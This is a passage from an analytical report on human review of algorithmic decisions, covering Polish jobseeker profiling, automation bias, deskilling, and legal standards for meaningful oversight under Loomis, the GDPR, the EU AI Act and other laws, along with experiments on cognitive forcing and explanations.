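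In early data from the labour ministry, clerks had changed only 0.58 percent of the classifications, although nearly half of the clerks had changed at least one. The share was still below 4 percent in later figures. If the software misclassified at least one person in 20, clerks who changed 0.58 percent of the results can't have corrected more than about 12 percent of its errors.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the rate was low because staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Workload figures support the first reason. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each clerk responsible for helping them into work. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. Nationally, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014. The next year, 69 percent of interviews took four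 minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question.

The software's design gave clerks a reason for the second worry. Clerks who accepted the proposed group had nothing more to do, but those who changed it had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered every change.

A small calculation shows how strongly such rules discourage overrides. Suppose that writing a justification causes the clerk 1 unit of trouble, blame for a wrong override causes 8, and blame for following a wrong classification causes 2, because the clerk can point to the software. If *p* is the clerk's estimate of the probability that the software is wrong, the clerk can expect 2*p* units of trouble from following it and 1 + 8(1 − *p*) from overriding it. Overriding brings less expected trouble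 only if *p* is more than 0.9. A clerk who is 80 percent sure that the software is wrong will therefore leave the result alone, although changing it would probably help the person across the desk.

If blame for following the software falls from 2 units to 1, the clerk gains nothing by overriding it, even when certain that it is wrong. Polish clerks may have been close to this position. Unemployed people couldn't appeal against their classification and might not know about it. One told the researchers that he had no idea which group he was in. Few people were therefore likely to complain to a supervisor that a clerk had failed to correct a mistake. Some clerks would presumably override the software anyway out of concern for the person, but the rules left them worse off for doing so.

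Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but they warn that people who must file a report after overriding a result may let it stand if they think they can't explain the change well. A clerk may have good reasons to doubt a result that are hard to put in writing, such as the impression that someone didn't understand a question.

Automation bias doesn't explain the Polish figures well, because many staff thought poorly of the software. Training these staff not to trust computers too much would have achieved little. According to AlgorithmWatch, a government evaluation found that 44 percent of local job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, conclude that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm despite being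 critical of it, partly because of policy and organisation. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, adds the staff's professionalism and the technology itself as influences.

The override rate also leaves out the decisions clerks made before the software calculated anything, which were how to put each question and which of the standard answers to tick. For example, the 22 possible answers to why someone had trouble finding work didn't include homelessness. One clerk ticked "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if it seemed to be personal hygiene. Clerks could also make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the score.

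These workarounds show that the clerks still used their judgement, but in ways nobody could check. A clerk could use them to help someone or to exclude that person from almost all support. The person couldn't see which answer the clerk had ticked, so couldn't correct it. By discouraging open disagreement, the ministry may have led some clerks to hide theirs, which also made its records a poor guide to how well the algorithm worked.

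A rule that discourages overrides will improve decisions on average if most overrides are wrong, as they seem to be for many bail judges. Green says researchers should test measures such as written justifications and approval by a supervisor. Such requirements alone don't stop people from overriding, since child-welfare workers in Allegheny County rejected faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But those workers could cite a family's history, while a Polish clerk with five minutes and a list of standard answers had less to put in a justification.

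The system ended because Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court, not because of anything the clerks did. The court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what personal data the tool used. The government then abolished the scoring.

### Who takes the blame

The person who signs a decision is the easiest one to blame when it is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

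Green, citing Elish, argues that policies requiring human oversight shift responsibility from the agency leaders and vendors who choose and design an algorithm to frontline staff who have little say in either. An agency can then take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its failures on the person who used it. Green thinks this shift would be harmful even if staff were good at catching errors, because leaders would still be less accountable.

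Green cites Austria's public employment service, the AMS, as an agency that argues both ways. It developed a statistical model that sorts jobseekers into three groups by their prospects of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes the model's purpose as making counselling more efficient and employment programmes more effective. The AMS praised the model's objectivity and precision, but when the public raised concerns, it called the model a mere "second opinion" that a human adviser would review.

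These claims are compatible only if the adviser has already formed an opinion. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, worry that in practice the algorithm's second opinion would become the first. The Polish acceptance rate supported their concern, but they had no record of how Austrian advisers behaved in regular use, because the AMS had only run the system as a test.

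Austria's data protection authority ruled against the system in August 2020, but on 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided that the system didn't breach European data protection law. Eurofound (2025) reports that the court confirmed the advisers' full authority over decisions, and PPC Land reports that their ability to override the model was among the court's reasons. But the AMS had already had to delete all the data, and according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* the project is definitively over.

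The ruling settles what Austrian advisers were entitled to do, but not what they would have done when many clients were waiting. Polish clerks had a similar entitlement and hardly used it. If the AMS had put the system into service, an adviser who accepted a wrong classification might have had to answer for a decision that the agency had encouraged by praising the model.

Detroit's police department blamed its staff after officers arrested a Black man because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green describes this as the first known arrest in the United States due to faulty face recognition. All three companies that produced the system blamed its users. The police chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the face recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

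The officers only partly fit Elish's description. They had the power not to make the arrest. Green accepts that they should have investigated more thoroughly and calls the match "clearly incorrect", so they probably could have discovered the error. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, they bear some responsibility.

But the department's leaders and its vendors put the officers in that position by introducing, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, software known to be less accurate on Black faces. Green reports that the chief himself put the system's error rate at 96 percent, so an officer who treats a match as an identification will almost always be wrong. Officers in London who used live face recognition thought its matches were right three times as often as they were. A police chief who relies on officers to reject nearly all of the software's matches ought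 to have evidence that they can do it. Green goes further and argues that no amount of human oversight could make the department's use of the system acceptable.

Disciplining the officers may have made their colleagues more careful with matches, since they now knew that following the software could get them into trouble. In the calculation above, this lowers how certain someone must be before an override is worthwhile. But it works only for errors that come to light. The victim of a wrongful arrest knows that the police have the wrong person. Someone whom the Polish software put in the wrong group might never have suspected it, and a patient who gets a bill for a few hundred dollars may just pay it.

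### Losing the skill to check

Even a reviewer who has plenty of time and nothing to fear must know how to do the task. People keep this skill by practising, and the software takes over much of the practice. Bainbridge made this point about plant operators in 1983. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies it to office work. It raises the question of when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, instead of writing them, will lose the feel for what a contract strategically leaves out. Such omissions take skill to notice because every sentence on the page may be correct.

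According to the article, better AI makes the problem worse because people hand over more of their work and use their own judgement less often. If so, the reviewer of a very accurate system gets less practice at the task and has fewer errors to learn from. Lawyers who trained before the software arrived could lose their drafting skill, while newly qualified lawyers who have only ever reviewed drafts may never acquire it.

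This reasoning is plausible, but the article supports it mainly with benchmark scores, which show how fast AI has improved but not that lawyers have got worse. The article also gives no data for its claim that in many cases the people overseeing AI could no longer do the job without it.

The best-known direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to point out such growths. The doctors there were experienced and still did some examinations without the AI. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of the 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in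 22.4 percent of the 648 unaided examinations from the three months afterwards.

The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but the AI may not have caused all of it, because the study compared two periods and other things changed between them. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would last or doctors would recover after some weeks without the AI.

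The doctors may also have kept their skill but become so used to seeing a box around each suspicious growth that they searched less actively when there were no boxes. They might recover quickly once they noticed, but a patient examined before then would be affected in the same way as if the doctor had lost skill. Active searching matters for oversight too, because a doctor can catch a growth that the AI has missed only by finding it without a prompt. The study didn't measure how often doctors did that while the AI was running.

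Spatola describes experimental work with similar results. Systems that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them think a problem through, led to greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. Detecting a system's errors is closer to an overseer's work than performing a colonoscopy unaided, though the result may reflect a loss of vigilance more than a loss of skill.

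Some doubt that the harm is large, and in a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez judged the evidence for it weak. People could also learn from working with AI if they found out afterwards whether they or the AI had been right, but a reviewer who only approves drafts and never hears how they turned out has little chance to do so.

The World Economic Forum article recommends that employers give staff regular practice without AI, just as airlines have pilots fly without the autopilot. In medicine, such practice could harm patients. Based on the colonoscopy trial that Sánchez cites, doctors who practised without AI on 100 patients would find precancerous growths in about 14 fewer of them than they would with it. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid that harm, but the hospital would have to give its doctors time to do it.

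## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Legislators often require human review without specifying what the reviewer has to do. Green surveyed 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings, and sorted them into three groups.

| Approach | Documents | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20, all of them laws or bills | People have rights against important decisions made with no human involvement |
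| Reliance on human discretion | 14, ten of them about American risk scores | Staff may depart from the algorithm's output |
| Demands for "meaningful" human input | 7, mostly guidance | A human must do more than rubber-stamp the output |

The limits on solely automated decisions mostly follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kenya and Argentina, for example, prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give people protections. Twelve of these laws and bills let people ask for a human to review a decision afterwards. Green objects that the limits rarely apply where the stakes are highest, because courts and welfare agencies already have a human make the final decision. An agency that doesn't can avoid the limits by adding someone who signs everything. A right to request human review also puts the burden on people who may not know they have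 that right.

Vendors and agencies tend to mention discretion when someone criticises their software. Allegheny County answered worries about its child-welfare score by stressing that supervisors had "full discretion". Some documents go further and demand meaningful human input, but Green found that none of them defines it precisely. Together, they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Green doubts that this is enough, since people with the power to override often use it badly and explanations can make them trust wrong outputs more.

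The main legal tests work very differently, as one example shows. Suppose a caseworker decides housing benefit claims using software that recommends granting or refusing each one. The caseworker may reject any recommendation without asking a supervisor, but follows 990 out of 1,000, usually after about a minute. The caseworker may have corrected all of the software's errors if it made ten, but at most a third of them if it made 30.

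### A score that may not decide the sentence

The best-known ruling that relies on discretion is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The judge nevertheless cited them as one reason for refusing probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

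Loomis argued that using COMPAS had denied him due process because its maker kept the formula secret, its scores described groups of offenders rather than him, and the scores took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers in his report, even though he couldn't see how the software weighed them. On the argument about group scores, the court expected judges to use their discretion in each case, and it noted that Wisconsin's corrections department predicted its own staff would disagree with such scores about 10 percent of the time.

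The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from treating them as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must include a warning about their weaknesses, including that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

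Loomis's sentence stood because the judge later said it "would have been exactly the same" without the scores. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that can't change any. Green thinks the court should instead have examined whether COMPAS was good enough and whether any algorithm should affect a sentence.

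This objection applies better to Loomis's own case than to the court's rules. The court allowed judges to use the scores to set conditions of supervision and to find low-risk offenders they could keep out of prison, though the second use is hard to reconcile with the ban on using scores to decide who is imprisoned. The other evidence may also justify several sentences, so a score could move a judge from one to another without being the only basis for either. But nobody could tell when this had happened. The judge gave the assurance only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people often don't notice that a score has influenced them.

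The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to meet. COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history, which was one of the judge's other reasons for refusing probation. If the caseworker's software draws on the claimant's file, the file will usually contain a reason that supports the software's output. Under the *Loomis* conditions, the caseworker could follow the software 990 times, as long as each decision also mentioned something from the file.

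### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. On the face of it, an organisation can avoid the article by having a human make the final decision.

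The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked what data the agency held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

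The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is already an automated decision when the score plays such "a determining role". Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have owed OQ an explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

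*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reads the judgment as applying even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, the caseworker's decisions would probably count as automated, since 990 out of 1,000 looks like "almost all cases". But the judgment concerned a score passed from one company to another, and the CJEU didn't examine how individual bank employees reviewed applications. A court might decide differently about a caseworker who works in the same agency as the software.

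In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as meaningful human review in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and claimed that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, nobody had given the drivers a hearing, and Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team based its final decision on a conversation with a driver after a temporary block. Fountain Court Chambers, a barristers' chambers with a member who assisted the drivers' side, reports that a lower court had accepted Uber's account of its human reviewers.

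The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the deactivations. Uber couldn't use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain the algorithm's decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Ola drivers had asked for information including a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", according to WageIndicator. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on all three rulings, reports that the court largely granted the drivers' requests. Uber was slow to comply. In October, a district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers* (Faragher, 2023).

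Under the Amsterdam approach, the benefits agency would have to prove that the caseworker's review was real. The ten overrides would help, and notes of conversations with claimants would help more. Records showing that the caseworker usually spent a minute on each claim would weaken the agency's case.

Even if a court decided that the caseworker's decisions were automated, they might still be lawful. National law can authorise automated benefit decisions, but the CJEU held that the safeguards must then include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. A claimant who persuaded the court that nobody had properly reviewed the claim might therefore get another review, perhaps by a colleague who uses the same software and has as many cases waiting.

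Some companies don't claim to have a reviewer. In a collective claim against Uber, the foundation WIE International alleges that the company sets drivers' pay for each ride and assigns rides without human intervention. If the courts agree, Uber couldn't easily solve the problem by hiring reviewers, because there would be too many decisions to check.

### Britain, California and Canada

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with rules that count a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement further, but ministers can make regulations about what counts.

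The Act also makes it less important whether human involvement is meaningful. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without a human, provided they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A benefits agency may well hold health data, so it could still matter a great deal whether the caseworker's involvement is meaningful.

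As Green reports, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office told organisations in guidance from 2020, before the Act, that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. It also warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. European data-protection authorities had given a similar warning in 2018. A caseworker who agreed 99 percent of the time would therefore need good evidence that they had assessed the claims.

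Green believes such warnings give only the appearance of quality control. If an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Staff could also lower their agreement rate by overriding cases at random.

California's privacy regulator has written a more specific test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A business using such software for these decisions must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply where a human is involved in the decision, which means that someone must:

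- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These rules cover businesses, not public agencies, so suppose the caseworker screens tenants for a large private landlord. The caseworker has the authority to reject a recommendation and may know how to interpret it. But a minute leaves little time to analyse the recommendation and the rest of the application, so the landlord would probably have to follow the rules. A reviewer who took longer and studied every application would meet the test even if they missed every error.

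Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies and covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so an agency can't avoid the directive by adding a reviewer. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact need "specific human intervention points", and "the final decision must be made by a human." If the caseworker worked for a Canadian federal agency, approving each claim after a minute would satisfy the second requirement. Whether it counted as a proper intervention point would depend on how the agency had designed the process.

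American state legislators have tried many other wordings. In a 2026 overview, Just Tech describes a Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal-justice decisions without "human involvement", which could mean very little. Under some bills, any human review of a healthcare document would let a business avoid disclosing that it used AI. A cursory review would then leave patients less informed than no review.

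Other bills would demand more of employers. One California bill, SB 947, would require a human reviewer to compile independent evidence about a worker before the employer fired or promoted that person on an algorithm's recommendation. Under that rule, the caseworker couldn't just find something in the file that agreed with the software. Another, SB 1011, would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have banned performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. That ban would have addressed the kind of pressure that discouraged Polish clerks from using the authority they had.

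### Who is responsible under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits counts as high-risk. If the Act covers the caseworker's software, its maker is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. The provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

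- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

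Neither article specifies how many minutes a reviewer needs or how often they should disagree, so the caseworker's 990 approvals wouldn't prove a breach. A regulator could still object if the software made its recommendations hard to reject, or if the agency hadn't trained the caseworker.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under such a rule, Detroit's police would have needed two people to confirm the false match before making the wrongful arrest. But EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate, and they are among the authorities most likely to use the technology.

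None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits, hiring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment would have changed when Articles 14 and 26 apply but not their wording.

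The Commission justified the delay partly by pointing out that the technical standards, which are meant to tell companies in more detail how to comply, weren't ready. It had requested them in May 2023, but when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote their 2025 paper, no standard had been published on how to make reviewers aware of automation bias. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

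### The clause on automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in its history to explain why legislators chose automation bias. The Commission included it in its first draft in April 2021. The European Parliament warned that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and referred to experiments, but the final Act doesn't include this explanation.

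Their main criticism is that the clause gives the duty to the provider, when it should go to the deployer instead or as well. The provider must enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias also depends on workload, training and fatigue, which the deployer controls. The company that made the caseworker's software could put a warning on every screen, but it has no influence over the number of claims waiting. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that one can read Article 26 as giving the deployer a similar duty, although it doesn't mention the bias.

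Awareness may also achieve little. Providers could treat the clause as a duty to tell people that the bias exists. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew their automated aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue for a stricter reading, in which providers must take measures to make automation bias less likely because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". This reading would make the clause more useful, but a provider could reply that the text only requires providers to enable awareness.

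A warning that does change behaviour could lead reviewers to reject more of the software's correct recommendations, because a provider might comply by encouraging them to doubt it. Those errors would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. The clause doesn't mention algorithm aversion, even though the EU's own researchers found that this was the problem among the recruiters and bankers they tested. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred human errors to a shift of power towards AI. That would be a defensible choice, but the Act doesn't explain it.

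The clause would also be hard to enforce. A court can't tell from one wrong decision whether automation bias caused it, because establishing a bias usually takes many decisions. Repeating the review as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on psychologists, who could examine what the reviewers had learned about the bias and how quickly they decided. Hundreds of one-minute reviews by the caseworker would suggest a lack of attention, but they wouldn't prove that a particular claimant lost money because of it.

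Some systems could escape the clause. Article 6 lets a provider decide that a system in a high-risk field isn't high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system that is only meant to support them, which is the danger Article 14 recognises. Nobody checks the provider's assessment before the system goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a provider whose software scores individual claimants would find it hard to use.

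Laux and Ruschemeier thought Parliament and the Council were unlikely to amend the Act soon, so they proposed that the technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with evidence on every relevant bias. That would be more flexible than a clause about one bias. But researchers still disagree about many of the causes and remedies, so companies might not know what the standard required.

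Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make a decision that counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Even if the software company designed its product well and the agency trained the caseworker, a court might find that the software had played the determining role.

### Whether the review has to work

Some of these tests concern what the reviewer is allowed to do, others concern what the reviewer actually does, and a few concern the resulting decisions.

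| Test | Reviewer's powers | Reviewer's conduct | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Discretion to reject the score | Gives other reasons for the sentence | – |
| GDPR, SCHUFA judgment | – | – | How closely decisions follow the score |
| GDPR, Amsterdam rulings | – | Investigates the case | – |
| UK guidance from 2020 | Authority and competence to disagree | Considers all relevant information | How often the reviewer agrees |
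| California | Knowledge and authority | Analyses the output and other information | – |
| Canada | Makes the final decision | Intervenes at set points | – |
| AI Act | Can understand, reject and stop the system; has training and authority | – | Effectiveness, on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading |

Where these legal tests depend on results, they mostly measure reviewers' agreement with the software. None of them sets a minimum rate for catching errors or a maximum rate for overriding correct outputs. An agency could comply with most of them even if its reviewers made decisions worse.

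The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to judging review by its results. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "meaningful" only if it actively improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible positive impact, such as preventing harm. By these definitions, the caseworker's authority and effort wouldn't be enough, and the agency would need to know whether claimants got better decisions because of the review. But the paper offers no legal interpretation, so a claimant couldn't enforce this standard in court.

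According to the paper, a decision can be automated even if a human supervises the system. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that when staff depend heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions. Under that presumption, the benefits agency would have to treat its software as deciding the claims, however much authority the caseworker had.

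Reviewers also don't always want to protect the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent them debt notices when the figures didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them, but many processed them without proper review because managers set targets for the number issued. These staff might have passed a test of whether they had the power to override a notice, but not one that required evidence of what they had checked.

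The EDPS also wants regular outside audits of how much reviewers depend on a system. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police followed the tool's recommendations 95 percent of the time. The EDPS accepts that such a high figure may reflect trust in the tool but says it raises doubts about whether officers exercised their own judgement. We can't tell from the figure whether they did without also estimating how often the tool is right.

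Judging review by its results requires knowing which decisions were right, which isn't always possible. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the employer invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the promised 80 percent. But that target isn't part of EU discrimination law, and a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the selection was fair.

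Court decisions are harder still to judge, because there may be no right answer apart from the one that a proper legal procedure produces. Housing benefit decisions are easier, because the rules define who is entitled to it. Someone with enough time could recheck a sample of the caseworker's 1,000 decisions against the original documents, and compare the errors in the software's recommendations with those that remain after review.

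## Changing how the assisted person reviews

Suppose the benefits agency rechecks a sample of claims and finds that the caseworker missed most of the software's errors. It can't afford a second person for each claim, so the same caseworker will keep using the software and checking it. The agency can still change what the caseworker sees and when, which claims need a check, and what the caseworker learns afterwards. It needs a change that raises the detection rate without raising the false override rate.

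### Judging the case before seeing the output

The agency could have the caseworker read the claim, record a decision, see the software's recommendation, and then keep or revise the decision. Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think about the case. Recording a decision first should also prevent anchoring on the software's answer. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends a related procedure that controls the order in which mental health experts in legal cases receive information, and argues that being aware of one's own bias isn't enough.

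The usual starting point is an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it failed to recognise that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In two designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In three forcing designs, they either made a choice before seeing the suggestion and could revise that choice afterwards, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

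| Design | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient, all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, though they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI did. Overall accuracy barely changed. These averages imply that people found the right ingredient on about 67 percent of the meals the AI got right, compared with about 72 percent without forcing. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgement works better than waiting half a minute.

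Recording a judgement first didn't help physicians in one experiment. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. All were told that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy was 90 percent in the first ten trials, then 60, 50 and finally zero.

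In the last ten trials, this group was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers hadn't become less accurate, so they must have abandoned correct ones. They had lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only 12.5 percent of all the physicians reported afterwards that the AI had got worse, and 37.5 percent did so when asked directly. The groups were small and few real systems fail this completely, but the result is a warning that physicians can form an independent judgement and still give it up. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, of 373 people, in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

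Recording a judgement before seeing the software's answer protects it from the software's influence, but doesn't help the reviewer decide which to believe when the two differ. An agency that rechecks some claims can also use the recorded judgements to see how accurate caseworkers are without the software, and how often a recommendation turned a right answer into a wrong one.

The main drawback is the time it takes. If deciding a claim unaided takes 25 minutes, a caseworker who decides every claim that way saves no time by having the software. The agency could require unaided decisions for a random tenth of claims, which would also give the caseworker some practice. People also dislike being slowed down. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more participants liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. *Accepting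 AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate more friction than people doing routine work, who tend to abandon such systems.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

In experiments, people have often accepted more of the software's recommendations, both right and wrong, when these came with explanations. Many designers expect explanations to help reviewers catch more errors, because a bad reason should reveal a bad recommendation.

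*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this with beer and book reviews, which participants classified as positive or negative, and with logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people worked under each condition. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, the AI was right 84 percent of the time, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Adding an explanation didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any task, even when a person had written the explanation. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw the argument for the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

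Showing people how a model works can also distract them from the case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices using a simple formula. Some saw the formula's workings and others only its predictions. Two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them much too high. People who saw the workings were less likely to correct these errors, apparently because there was too much to take in. They corrected the errors better when they estimated the price before seeing the formula. When the screen showed a warning that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared.

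A newer experiment makes it possible to calculate both override rates. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI that was right 75 percent of the time gave them an overall verdict. Some participants also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, some saw explanations, and some saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations.

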